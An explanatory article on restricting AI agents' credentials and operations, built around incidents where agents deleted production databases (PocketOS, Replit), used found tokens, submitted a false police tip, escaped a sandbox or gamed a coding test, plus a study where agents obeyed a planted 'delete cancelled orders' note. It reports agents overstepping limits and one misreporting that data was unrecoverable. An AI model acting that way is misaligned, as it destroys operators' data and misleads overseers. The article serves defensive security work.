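An agent with open internet access has, in effect, every public website on its allowlist. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026, reviews what Claude models did with such access. It groups the actions into four categories: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and using URL shorteners to get around limits in a tool for fetching pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic rated the real-world impact as minimal.

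In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip through a police website. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model had been told to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, it filled in the tip form and indicated that it might have information. The tip was marked as spam in the website's records, and nobody forwarded it to the police.

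The model's instructions barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". The model sent the false homicide tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that police criticised the company for the delay.

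The form was open to the public, so the model needed no credentials to use it. A proxy that permitted only GET requests would probably have stopped the submission, because forms that submit information normally use POST. It would also have blocked every legitimate POST submission. Checking the request alone could not have distinguished this tip from a true one, since a real witness could have typed the same words.

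Other cases in the review involved credentials that nobody meant the agent to have. Bot Mutiny describes how Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to query the server behind it. In a separate case, the same model took a token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried a database without paying the usual fee. An operator who lists only the keys issued to an agent would miss the tokens in both cases.

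Anthropic attributes most of these actions to what it calls persistence, where Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. In the police case, however, it thinks the model was only producing example content. The company has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The shop can't disconnect its agent from the database and the refunds API, so it needs to know what the agent could do with them.

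### Listing the operations, host by host

An operator can build this list without watching the agent work, using the server's documentation and permission settings, which show what the agent could do. The agent's task description is a bad starting point because it covers only what the agent is supposed to do.

1. **List the hosts.** Start with the allowlist and write out what each wildcard covers. Add the hosts that tools outside the sandbox can reach, such as MCP servers and web-page fetchers. A proxy log helps to find forgotten entries. Docker's log, for example, gives each host the agent contacted, the rule that applied and the number of requests. But a log covers only past use, so a host that is missing from it may still be reachable.

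2. **List the credentials for each host.** Look in environment variables, configuration files and the folders the agent can read. Include credentials that the agent can use but not read, because some proxies, Docker's among them, add a login to requests on the way out. Then ask what the host offers to someone with no credentials, and what would happen if the agent used a key that came from somebody else.

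3. **List the operations each credential permits.** For an ordinary web API, compare the API reference with the key's permissions. If the documentation is vague about what a key may do, assume that it may do everything. For GraphQL, go through the mutations in the schema, which is the server's description of its own operations. For a database, ask the server. If the shop's agent logs in to PostgreSQL as `support_agent`, this query lists the tables it can delete from:

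   `SELECT oid::regclass FROM pg_class WHERE relkind IN ('r','p') AND has_table_privilege('support_agent', oid, 'DELETE');`

   Repeat it with `UPDATE` and `TRUNCATE`, which can destroy just as much data.

4. **Follow the indirect effects.** A stored function may run with more rights than the account that calls it. Deleting a row may delete others that depend on it. In PostgreSQL this can happen even if the account has no permission to delete from the second table, so an agent that can't delete invoices directly might still remove them by deleting a customer. For web APIs, look for functions that send email, fetch a web address or notify another system, since these extend the agent's reach beyond the listed hosts.

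5. **Mark what each operation could break.** Note whether it reads, adds, overwrites, removes or sends data, which business rule it could violate and which facts would settle the matter.

6. **Try the doubtful ones.** Use a test environment with the same permissions and invented data. Include a few operations that ought to fail, because permission settings are easy to misread.

Part of the shop's list might look like this:

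| Host | Operation | Rule at risk | Facts needed to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer database | Look up an order | None of the three | None |
| Customer database | Delete an invoice | Keep invoices for seven years | The invoice's date |
| Customer database | Delete a customer | Every order belongs to a customer | Whether any orders refer to the customer |
| Customer database | Change an order's price | Refunds never exceed the order's value | The price the customer paid |
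| Refunds API | Issue a refund | Refunds never exceed the order's value | The order's price and earlier refunds |
| Refunds API | Delete a refund record | Refunds never exceed the order's value | Whether the shop paid the refund |

The shop's agent has no obvious need to change prices or delete refund records, so the shop can consider removing those operations. The shop should also repeat this review whenever a service changes. If a supplier adds a delete function to an API, the agent may be able to use it even though the allowlist hasn't changed. Anthropic similarly warns that remote tools can change their behaviour at any time after someone has approved them.

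## Tracing real data losses to the control that was missing

Before anything goes wrong, the shop can list what its agent could do. After a loss, an investigator can follow the same path backwards, from the missing data to the call that removed it and the controls that let it through. A call usually needs several things to succeed, and removing any one of them would have stopped it, so it is useful to ask which ones the organisation could have removed while still letting the agent do its job. This is more useful than blaming one party, such as the model, the hosting company or the customer, as public accounts tend to do.

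### Going through an incident layer by layer

1. **Find the call that did the damage.** Write down the exact command or request, the credential it used and the server that accepted it. "The AI deleted the database" isn't specific enough to test a control against.
2. **List what the call needed.** The model had to request it, the agent had to hold a working credential, the network had to permit the connection and the service had to accept the request. For the loss to be permanent, there also had to be no usable copy.
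3. **Try the controls one at a time.** For each, ask whether it would have stopped this call and whether the agent could still have done its task. Keep a separate note of controls that would only have made the damage reversible.
4. **Separate facts from inferences.** A server log can establish that a request arrived. Any statement that a control "would have stopped it" is an inference, although some such inferences are very safe.

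### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how an agent deleted the company's production database, the live one that its customers depended on. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, the company that hosted the database, gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

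The agent was Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, a disk that holds a service's data. Crane says nobody had asked it to delete anything.

To delete the volume, the agent needed an API token, a string of characters that works as a login. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains for its services. According to Crane, Railway gave no warning that the token also allowed every other operation in its API, including deleting volumes.

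The agent then used `curl`, a common program for sending web requests, to send this to Railway's GraphQL API:

`mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }`

The call was valid. Railway's server accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held production data. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. It also deleted the volume's backups, and the newest copy PocketOS could still restore was three months old.

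The next morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers had no account in the restored database, although the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

Railway recovered the data about two days after the deletion. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both say the recovery took 30 minutes once the two were in contact. But Crane had alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion, and more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible.

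### Where the accounts differ

Crane wrote his post before the recovery, and Abdelwahab wrote his afterwards. They agree on the request itself, but not on everything around it:

| Point | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| The token | Every Railway token has full power over the API | Narrower tokens existed, but this one had the widest access |
| The backups | Railway kept them in the volume, so they went with it | The deletion made them look unavailable, and Railway also keeps offsite copies |
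| The data | Three months of records were gone | The customer has all its data back |

Crane and Abdelwahab are each partly right about the token. Railway's *Public API* documentation, as it stood in December 2026, lists tokens for a whole account, for one workspace and for one environment within a project, so Crane was wrong that nobody could limit a token to one environment. But the page describes no way to limit any of these tokens to particular operations, such as managing domains. If the domains belonged to the live service, the narrowest token for managing them would have been one for the production environment, which might well have been able to delete the production volume too. Abdelwahab's remark that "the right scope existed" is therefore doubtful.

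Crane's description of the backups matches Railway's documentation, whose *Backups* page still warned in December 2026 that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The offsite copies that Abdelwahab mentions are meant for disasters such as a data centre failure, and PocketOS evidently couldn't restore from them without Railway's help. A copy that customers can't see or restore might still save their data, but they can't plan on it as a backup.

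The least reliable evidence is the agent's "confession". When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether environments shared the volume. It also listed safety rules it had broken. This explanation is plausible, but the model generated it afterwards in answer to an angry question, and it isn't a record of what led to the call. It also doesn't explain how the agent came to choose that volume. The rules are better established, since Crane says they match Cursor's documented instructions and PocketOS's project rules.

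Later retellings add errors. Leib credits Cursor with the safeguards that Railway introduced and calls it "Railway's AI code editor", though Cursor belongs to a different company, Anysphere. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic by the time the data was restored (*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026), but Crane quotes Cursor's earlier documentation, which described guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production environments.

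Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), published on 1 May, announced that volumes deleted through the API would now remain recoverable for 48 hours, as volumes deleted in the dashboard already did. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now also delays deleting the backups and will look again at how it presents the choice of token. Railway's Guardrails product would not have stopped the call, because its two policies at the time restricted only public domains and a type of network connection.

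### Would each control have stopped the call?

**Written rules** were in place but did not stop the call. Crane says both Cursor's instructions and the project's own rules covered destructive actions.

**File limits.** The agent couldn't have used the token if it couldn't read the file that held it. A limit on file access would therefore have prevented the loss, provided that it covered that file and the agent couldn't read another token with the same power. Crane says only that the file was unrelated to the task, and Abdelwahab says only that the token was on the user's machine. If the file was inside the project folder, a rule that confined the agent to that folder would have left the token readable. So would a sandbox with defaults like Claude Code's, which let commands read most of the disk.

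Some critics told Crane that he had given the agent too much access. He replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it," according to Information Age. The distinction matters for blame, but the server handles the agent's request the same way in either case.

**Network limits.** An egress allowlist without `backboard.railway.app`, the host that received the request, would have blocked the deletion, whichever token the agent had found. This would have suited a task that involved only code. If the task needed Railway's API, for instance to correct a setting in staging, the allowlist would have had to include the host, and the deletion would have got through. Crane doesn't describe the task in enough detail to tell which was the case.

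A proxy that decrypts traffic could have rejected any request containing `volumeDelete`, but only if someone had written that rule in advance. Crane believed the token could only manage domains, so he would have needed to list its permitted operations before he knew to write the rule.

**Narrower credentials.** A token limited to staging would have been enough for the agent's staging task, and the server would have rejected its use to delete a production volume. This would have helped only if the agent had no access to the broader token, so PocketOS also needed a limit on the agent's file access.

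**Approval.** A person could have refused the call if Cursor had asked for approval and the person had recognised the danger. The request identified the volume by a string of letters and digits and did not mention production. Someone who knew that the agent was working on staging might reasonably have approved it. An automatic check could have done better by looking up the volume's environment in Railway before letting the call run.

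Crane wants service APIs to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as one sent by text message. An extra parameter confirming the deletion probably wouldn't have helped, because the agent could have filled it in.

**Delayed deletion and separate backups** would not have stopped the call, but either would have made the loss much smaller. Railway made deleted volumes restorable in August 2025 (Railway, 2025), and at the time of the incident its dashboard delayed deletion by 48 hours, but its API did not. An investigator should therefore ask whether the same operation can be carried out by a route that lacks the safeguard. Railway now recommends its MCP server, which gives agents a fixed set of tools and leaves no token on disk, but an agent that finds an old token can still use `curl`.

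PocketOS could have prevented this loss with fairly little effort by keeping the domain token where the agent couldn't read it. Railway was better placed to limit the damage, because a delay in the API protects all its customers, including those who have forgotten where their tokens are.

### The same call, sent by a person

Eleven days earlier, another Railway customer had lost production data through `volumeDelete`. In antjanlaban's *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a post on Railway's help forum, the customer explains that two volumes were attached to the same place and the database wouldn't start. The customer then deleted the wrong one through the API. The post doesn't mention AI.

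The controls that might have stopped the PocketOS agent would not have prevented this loss. This customer meant to delete a volume, needed Railway's API to do it and was entitled to the credential. A token limited to one environment wouldn't have helped either, because both volumes belonged to the same service. Delayed deletion would have saved the data, but a Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard.

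So the missing delay was not a problem specific to AI agents, and Railway's staff knew about it before the PocketOS incident.

### Replit's deletion of a production database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent nine days building an application on Replit, a platform where an agent builds software from people's descriptions. SaaStr's own account says the agent then deleted a production database with 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 of companies.

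Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. SaaStr reports that the agent ran the destructive commands after its queries came back empty. The explanation that it "panicked" comes from the agent, so, as with PocketOS, it shouldn't count as a finding. The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't roll back the database, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data anyway. He might have lost it for good if he had believed the agent, so people should check with the service what they can still recover.

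SaaStr had not realised that the application used one database for both development and live data. The agent needed a connection to that database for ordinary work, so limits on files and hosts couldn't have prevented the deletion without also stopping the work. A separate development database would have prevented it, provided the agent had no login to the production one. A read-only login during the freeze would probably have worked too, because the server would then have enforced the freeze, which Lemkin could only ask the agent to follow.

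Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced automatic separation of the two databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Separation removes the direct route to live data, but according to Replit's documentation, publishing an application applies the agent's structural changes to the production database, including deleted columns and tables. Anyone who publishes without reviewing those changes could still lose live data.

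### A deleted Documents folder

In the Cursor forum thread *Critical incident*, the missing control was a sandbox. An agent on Windows left its code repository and deleted the user's Documents folder. A reply calls this a known issue. Cursor protected files outside the repository from its editing tools but not from terminal commands, which ran with all the user's permissions. On macOS, a Seatbelt sandbox added another layer of protection, but Windows had no equivalent at the time of the reply.

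An operating system limit on writing outside the repository would have stopped the deletion without interfering with the coding task. Controls on tokens or network access would have made no difference, because the deletion needed neither.

### The cases against the controls

The table also includes a case from September 2026, in which a developer reported losing 48,218 files when an agent's clean-up script followed links out of a test copy. The entries are inferences about what each control would have done, except for the recoveries at PocketOS and Replit.

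| Case | File limits | Host allowlist | Narrower credentials | Delay or separate copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Stop the call if they hide the token | Stops it, unless the task needs Railway's API | Stop it if no broader token is readable | Makes it reversible; Railway recovered the data |
| Railway customer, 13 April | No effect | No effect, as the customer needed the API | No effect, as both volumes belonged to one service | Makes it reversible |
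| Replit | No effect | No effect, as the agent needed the database | Stop it if development has its own database | Makes it reversible; Lemkin recovered the data |
| Documents folder | Stop the call | No effect | No effect | Makes it reversible |
| 48,218 files | Stop it if the originals are read-only | No effect | No effect | Makes it reversible, apart from work since the last copy |

The control in the last column helps in every case, which is a good argument for starting there. But it covers only data loss, and restoring the database won't reverse a refund that an agent has paid out or an email that sent a customer's data to a stranger.

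For the shop, the Replit case is the closest match, because its agent also needs a connection to live data.

### What publicised failures can't show

These cases show that certain failures are possible, but not how common they are. Calculating a rate would require the number of agents with access to live data and a count of all losses, including unpublished ones.

The AI Incident Database isn't designed to supply either figure. It lists PocketOS as incident 1469 and the Replit case as incident 1152, but these are serial numbers for AI incidents of every kind. An incident generally needs a report published elsewhere to get its own entry. The database also groups later cases with the same causes, harms and AI system under the first one, so a hundred similar deletions could appear as a single incident.

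Its categories don't identify missing controls either. An automatic classifier filed the PocketOS case under "lack of capability or robustness", which describes the model and leaves out the token and the immediate deletion. Surveys don't show which controls were missing. Information Age cites one by Rubrik, a security company, in which 86% of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders expected agents to outpace their organisation's guardrails within a year. That figure measures expectations, and Rubrik has a commercial interest in the result.

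Publicity also affects which losses people hear about. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days, according to Leib. The customer who sent the same call by hand got one reply, and Railway's forum software later marked the question as solved because nobody had added to it. Railway changed the API only after the PocketOS incident. Cases with an AI agent, a startling quotation and an angry founder are probably over-represented. A company that loses data but has a good backup has little reason to tell anyone.

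The same selection makes it hard to judge controls by their failures. Written instructions failed at PocketOS and Replit, but an instruction that an agent follows produces no incident to report. The controlled tests by Lee and colleagues are better evidence of how far to trust instructions, because they counted both obeyed and broken rules. An organisation can collect similar evidence about its own controls by logging the calls they block. If the shop's database blocks forty deletions in a month, the shop learns how often its own agent attempts deletions it shouldn't, which published incidents can't show.

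## Limiting what the agent's credentials can do

The simplest way to make a database refuse an agent's deletions is to give the agent a login without permission to delete. This works against both mistakes and attacks, because the server checks the login's permissions regardless of why the agent sent the statement. Many organisations instead run agents on an employee's login or on a key shared with other programs.

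### How a service decides

When a service receives a request, it first authenticates the sender by verifying who is behind the password or token. It then checks whether that identity is authorised to perform the operation. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), call the identity a principal and describe it as the "unit of accountability". If an agent shares an employee's login, the two are one principal, so the service has to permit both the same operations, and its logs can't show which of them acted.

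PostgreSQL's *Privileges* explains how the second check works in a database. The role (a login or group of logins) that creates a table normally owns it. At first, only the owner and superusers (administrators exempt from permission checks) can use the table. Everyone else needs a grant, which covers one kind of operation on one object, so permission to delete saved carts doesn't include permission to delete invoices. The right to drop a table comes with ownership and can't be granted separately, so the agent should never log in as the role that created the tables.

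Web APIs often use tokens for the same purpose. A token's scope is the set of operations it allows, such as looking up refunds or issuing them. The provider decides how narrow a scope can be. If the refunds API offered only keys with full access, the shop could put its own small program between the agent and the API. The program would hold the key and forward only requests to look up or issue refunds.

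The usual name for the aim here is least privilege, meaning that each program has only the permissions its job requires.

### Hardy's confused deputy

Programs with more permissions than they need caused trouble long before AI agents. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time:

1. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file for its debugging output.
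2. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, SYSX. To make this possible, staff gave it a licence to write to any file in SYSX.
3. The company's billing file was in SYSX too.
4. A user named the billing file as the place for the debugging output.
5. The operating system saw that the compiler had its licence and let it overwrite the billing file.

Checking file names in the compiler wouldn't have solved the problem. Users had good reasons to send output to other directories, sometimes even to SYSX, and a list of sensitive files would have needed updating whenever someone added a sensitive file. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's rights, and had no way to specify which to use. This is an example of ambient authority, where a program names an object and an operation, and the system allows the request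 if any of the program's permissions covers it.

Tymshare first let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as unforgeable tickets that prove the holder may use a particular object. The user would give the compiler a ticket for the output file. A user who wasn't allowed to write to the billing file couldn't give the compiler a ticket for it.

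An agent that uses its user's full rights is in much the same position as the compiler. NVIDIA notes that coding agents run command-line tools with the same permissions as the user. Suppose the shop's agent uses the support manager's login, and a stranger emails, "Please delete the saved cart of customer 5077." The database deletes the cart the stranger named because the manager's login has permission to delete it.

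Agents are harder to fix than the compiler was. The compiler had separate code for its statistics and for the user's output, so programmers could attach the right authority to each, but a language model receives its instructions and the stranger's email as one stretch of text. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) and doubts that anyone will fully fix the problem. The article also cites a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes a party's content, the model's privileges should drop to that party's.

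For the shop, this means the agent can access only what customer 4182 could while it handles an email from her. The shop needs better evidence of her identity than the sender's address, which anyone can forge. It could also borrow from Hardy's solution by giving the agent a `delete_cart` tool already tied to her cart, with no argument for naming another customer.

### When nobody deceives the agent

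Unlike Hardy's compiler, which overwrote the billing file because a user named it, an agent can choose a harmful action by itself. Anthropic treats harmful actions that no one asked for as a separate category of risk from attacks. It reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task and searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. The PocketOS agent likewise deleted the volume with no attacker involved.

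Limiting the agent to the email author's privileges does little in such cases if the author is the shop's owner, who can do almost anything. It also wouldn't protect customer 4182's invoices if the shop allowed her to delete them. The agent's permissions therefore have to be narrow even when it works for people the shop trusts.

Anthropic leaves open whether an agent should have its own identity or inherit its user's permissions, and suggests a blend of the two may be right. For the shop, a sensible blend would be a separate login for the agent, further limited to the customer whose email it is handling.

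### Separating, shortening and hiding credentials

An agent that works on a test copy should have only credentials that the production server rejects. NVIDIA recommends starting each sandbox with an empty or minimal set of credentials and adding what the task requires. Ideally, a credential broker, a program outside the agent's control, supplies short-lived tokens on demand. Claude Cowork's virtual machine gets a token with reduced permissions for each session, and revoking that token doesn't affect the user's own credentials.

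A short token lifetime mainly limits the use of stolen tokens. It does much less to limit an agent that legitimately holds one, since the agent could complete a nine-second deletion like the one at PocketOS well before a 15-minute token expired.

Secret injection keeps the credential away from the agent. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company adopted it for a hosted agent service. In the original design, Claude's code ran in the same container as the credentials, so an attacker could steal them just by getting Claude to read its own environment. Anthropic moved the tokens for custom tools to a vault outside the sandbox. A tool call now goes to a proxy with a token that identifies the session. The proxy fetches the matching credential from the vault and calls the outside service, so neither the model nor the agent program receives the credential.

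Anthropic didn't want to rely on narrow scopes alone, because that means assuming a model can't do much with a limited token. Hiding a powerful credential isn't enough either, since an agent can misuse a key it never sees. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) assessed a vault against eight threats and rated three at or near high priority even with the vault in place. It recommends separate identities for reading and writing, and fixed checks, run outside the model, on each request. The shop should both hide the refund key and limit its scope.

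An ordinary web proxy can't add a password to a database connection. The shop could use a connection pooler such as PgBouncer, which accepts connections from programs and logs in to the database with its own password.

### Grants for the shop's database

Suppose the agent's database work consists of looking up orders and deleting saved carts when customers ask. An administrator could create this role and then give it a password:

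```sql
CREATE ROLE support_agent LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON orders TO support_agent;
GRANT SELECT, DELETE ON saved_carts TO support_agent;
```

If the agent now sends `DELETE FROM invoices WHERE customer_id = 4182`, the database returns "permission denied for table invoices", no matter how the script built the statement.

The role can do more than these grants list. By default, PostgreSQL lets every role run every function. If the shop's `purge_customer` function runs with its owner's rights, the agent could still delete invoices by calling it. The administrator can withdraw the default permission with `REVOKE EXECUTE ON FUNCTION purge_customer(integer) FROM PUBLIC`, and then grant it to the roles that need it.

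An agent that only answers questions doesn't need the DELETE permission. Anthropic observes that organisations can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more broadly than one that writes to production. But read-only access can still be very broad. PostgreSQL's built-in role `pg_read_all_data` can read every table, so an agent with that role could put one customer's address in an email to another. Grants on single tables or columns are safer.

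A DELETE grant covers the whole table, so a role that can delete one cart can delete all of them with the single statement `DELETE FROM saved_carts`. Leaving out the SELECT permission makes this worse, because the database requires it for any condition that refers to a column. A role with DELETE alone could empty the table but couldn't delete just one customer's cart.

Row-level security limits which rows a role can use. The shop could add a small table, `agent_task`, that links each agent login to the customer whose email it is handling. The program that receives the emails would fill in this table, and the agent could read it but not change it:

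```sql
GRANT SELECT ON agent_task TO support_agent;
ALTER TABLE saved_carts ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY website_carts ON saved_carts TO website
  USING (true);
CREATE POLICY agent_carts ON saved_carts TO support_agent
  USING (customer_id = (SELECT t.customer_id FROM agent_task t
                        WHERE t.login = current_user));
```

While the table links `support_agent` to customer 4182, even `DELETE FROM saved_carts` removes only her carts. Without the `website_carts` policy, the shop's own website could lose access to the carts, because row-level security hides all rows from any ordinary role that has no policy. Agents that work in parallel need separate logins. Some set-ups keep the customer's number in a session variable instead of a table, but a script that can run its own SQL can change that variable.

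PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* lists exceptions, including that superusers and, normally, table owners bypass the policies, and that the policies don't apply to TRUNCATE, which empties a table. PostgreSQL can also block a change to a forbidden row without reporting an error. In the documentation's example, a user tries to change the administrator's record and gets `UPDATE 0`, meaning that no rows changed. The shop's agent would similarly get `DELETE 0` if it tried to delete another customer's cart. The cart would be safe, but the agent couldn't tell whether the cart was forbidden or didn't exist, and might tell someone that the cart was gone.

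### Which rules permissions can enforce

Permissions work well for rules that depend only on who makes the request, the type of operation and the object it affects, but badly for rules that depend on current data, totals or time.

| Rule | What decides it | Can permissions enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never deletes invoices | Login and table | Yes, with no DELETE grant |
| The agent never reads customers' addresses | Login and column | Yes, with column grants |
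| The agent deletes only the current customer's carts | Login and row | Yes, with a row policy |
| The shop keeps invoices for seven years | The invoice's date | Partly: a row policy can check the date |
| Every order belongs to a customer | Whether any orders refer to the customer | Only by forbidding the agent to delete customers |
| Refunds never exceed the order's value | The order's price and earlier refunds | Only by forbidding the agent to issue refunds |
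| The agent deletes at most 20 carts an hour | A count over time | No |

Unlike a grant, a row policy can compare an invoice's date with today's. But PostgreSQL applies the policy to each row separately, so a policy that accepts one cart will accept a thousand similar ones. The shop can't forbid refunds because issuing them is part of the agent's job, so it needs a check in the refunds API to enforce its refund rule. It also needs constraints or triggers for the rules that its database should apply to every login.

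### Is this too much work?

Someone has to create, renew and eventually retire each narrow credential, and many organisations haven't taken on that work. Pogorelec (2026) reports on a Postman survey of nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives in *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running*. About a third of companies gave each agent its own identity, while three in ten respondents let agents use the same credentials as any other API client. Companies that described themselves as "API-first" were better organised in most respects, but 43.2% of them let agents share ordinary credentials, compared with 23.0% of companies that weren't API-first at all. The API-first companies also ran many more agents.

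The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports similar results from a survey of 228 IT and security professionals. It found that 43% of organisations used shared service accounts and 31% let agents work under human identities. Three-quarters of respondents said agents often get more access than they need. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, so the figures deserve some caution.

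Counts of actual software are less open to that objection. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) found 7,973 live servers that offered tools to agents over the internet. Of these, 29% used static tokens or API keys, and 30% used OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account. Many of the others required no login. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 53% used static keys or personal tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth.

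The best evidence for the objection is a SANS Institute survey. It found that 92% of firms don't replace machine credentials every 90 days, according to SC Media's *Survey: 92% fail to rotate machine credentials*. A firm that can't keep up with its existing keys will struggle with several times as many. But this seems a better argument for tokens that expire automatically than for keeping a few powerful keys that nobody replaces.

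These figures describe common practice and don't measure how much work narrow credentials take. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 32% of respondents weren't sure how much time they spend handling credentials for a typical agent. The shop has one agent and two services, so the work is probably a few hours plus a review when something changes. A company with hundreds of agents would need central tools, and could start with the credentials that can delete data or pay out money. Separate identities also save effort after an incident, because the company can cut off one agent without locking out an employee or breaking other programs.

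### Trying the forbidden operations

The shop should test these permissions with the agent's own credential, on a copy of the system with invented data. A superuser's login wouldn't test them, because grants and row policies don't restrict superusers. An administrator can check the grants quickly with `SET ROLE support_agent`, but this doesn't test the agent's login or the pooler. A copy made with PostgreSQL's `pg_dump` doesn't include roles, so the administrator has to recreate them with the same attributes and memberships.

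With customer 4182 entered in `agent_task`, the agent's credential should give these results:

| Attempt | Expected result |
|---|---|
| `SELECT * FROM orders LIMIT 1` | One order |
| `DELETE FROM invoices WHERE customer_id = 4182` | Permission denied |
| `SELECT purge_customer(4182)` | Permission denied |
| `TRUNCATE saved_carts` | Permission denied |
| `DROP TABLE saved_carts` | An error, because the agent doesn't own the table |
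| `DELETE FROM saved_carts WHERE customer_id = 5077` | `DELETE 0` |
| `DELETE FROM saved_carts` | Only customer 4182's carts disappear |
| Delete a refund record through the test API | The API refuses |
| Log in to production with the test credential | The server refuses |

An administrator should count the carts before and after the two cart deletions, because the agent's login can't see other customers' rows. The order look-up has to succeed, or the refusals may only mean that the login is broken.

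## Putting retention, data and deletion rules in the database and the API

Limiting the permissions of the agent's login keeps the agent from deleting the shop's invoices. But the website, the staff's tools and the maintenance scripts use other logins, and some of those need permission to delete. A rule in the database or the API applies to all of these logins, so it still applies if somebody later connects an agent with the wrong login.

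### Clark and Wilson's vetted procedures

David Clark and David Wilson made the case for such rules in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). Military computer security at the time was mostly about who could read secrets. Clark and Wilson argued that businesses worry more about fraud and error, so they need to control how records change. *The Clark-Wilson Model*, a University of Texas lecture, gives the example of a bank, where the day's opening funds plus deposits minus withdrawals should equal the closing funds. An employee who can edit any balance directly can break that equation, by mistake or on purpose.

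Their main remedy is the well-formed transaction. Users can change protected records only by running vetted procedures, each of which takes the records from one consistent state to another. A bank's transfer procedure, for example, takes from one account exactly what it adds to another. The system keeps a list of which users may run which procedures on which records, and it logs every run.

Clark and Wilson combined this with separation of duty, which divides a task so that nobody can commit fraud alone. When a company buys goods, different people might authorise the order, record the delivery, record the supplier's invoice and authorise the payment. Likewise, a person who certifies a procedure may not also run it.

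Few systems follow the whole Clark-Wilson model. Nash and Poland describe a widely used product for protecting financial transactions that did not meet the model's rules, even though its policy was sensible and included separation of duty. The shop can use both ideas without adopting every rule.

Separation of duty matters more now that agents write code. If the shop's agent could create a database procedure and then run it, the procedure would protect the data no better than giving the agent raw SQL access. Someone other than the agent has to review and install each procedure.

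### Raw SQL or a few operations

An agent that writes its own SQL is like the bank employee who can edit any balance. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) presents an SQL agent with full database access and no AI-specific protection as a naive first design. A developer can instead write and test a few operations, such as `delete_cart`, and give the agent only those.

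In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) measured how much damage raw SQL can do when the agent's login has only the permissions that database vendors recommend for an application. They first ran a fixed set of mistakes by script, without a model. On PostgreSQL, MySQL and MariaDB, the restricted login blocked every table drop, a quarter of the mass deletions and none of the mass updates. An application normally needs to delete and update rows, so the recommended permissions allow both.

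The researchers then gave small language models a simulated shop to work on. On PostgreSQL, agents permanently destroyed protected original records in 21 of 432 trials with an unrestricted login, and in 21 of 432 with the restricted one. About half of the losses with the unrestricted login came from a task in which the agent had to summarise recent support notes, and one note contained an instruction for "automated assistants" to delete every cancelled order first. Agents that read the note on PostgreSQL obeyed it 43% of the time.

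The four main models had 8 to 12 billion parameters, so these rates are probably higher than a leading model's would be. But the scripted results don't depend on the model. If a login has permission to delete orders, the database will carry out a mistaken deletion from any agent using that login.

The note would have had little effect if the agent had been limited to narrow operations. An agent that can delete data only through `delete_cart`, which is tied to the current customer's cart, cannot delete every cancelled order.

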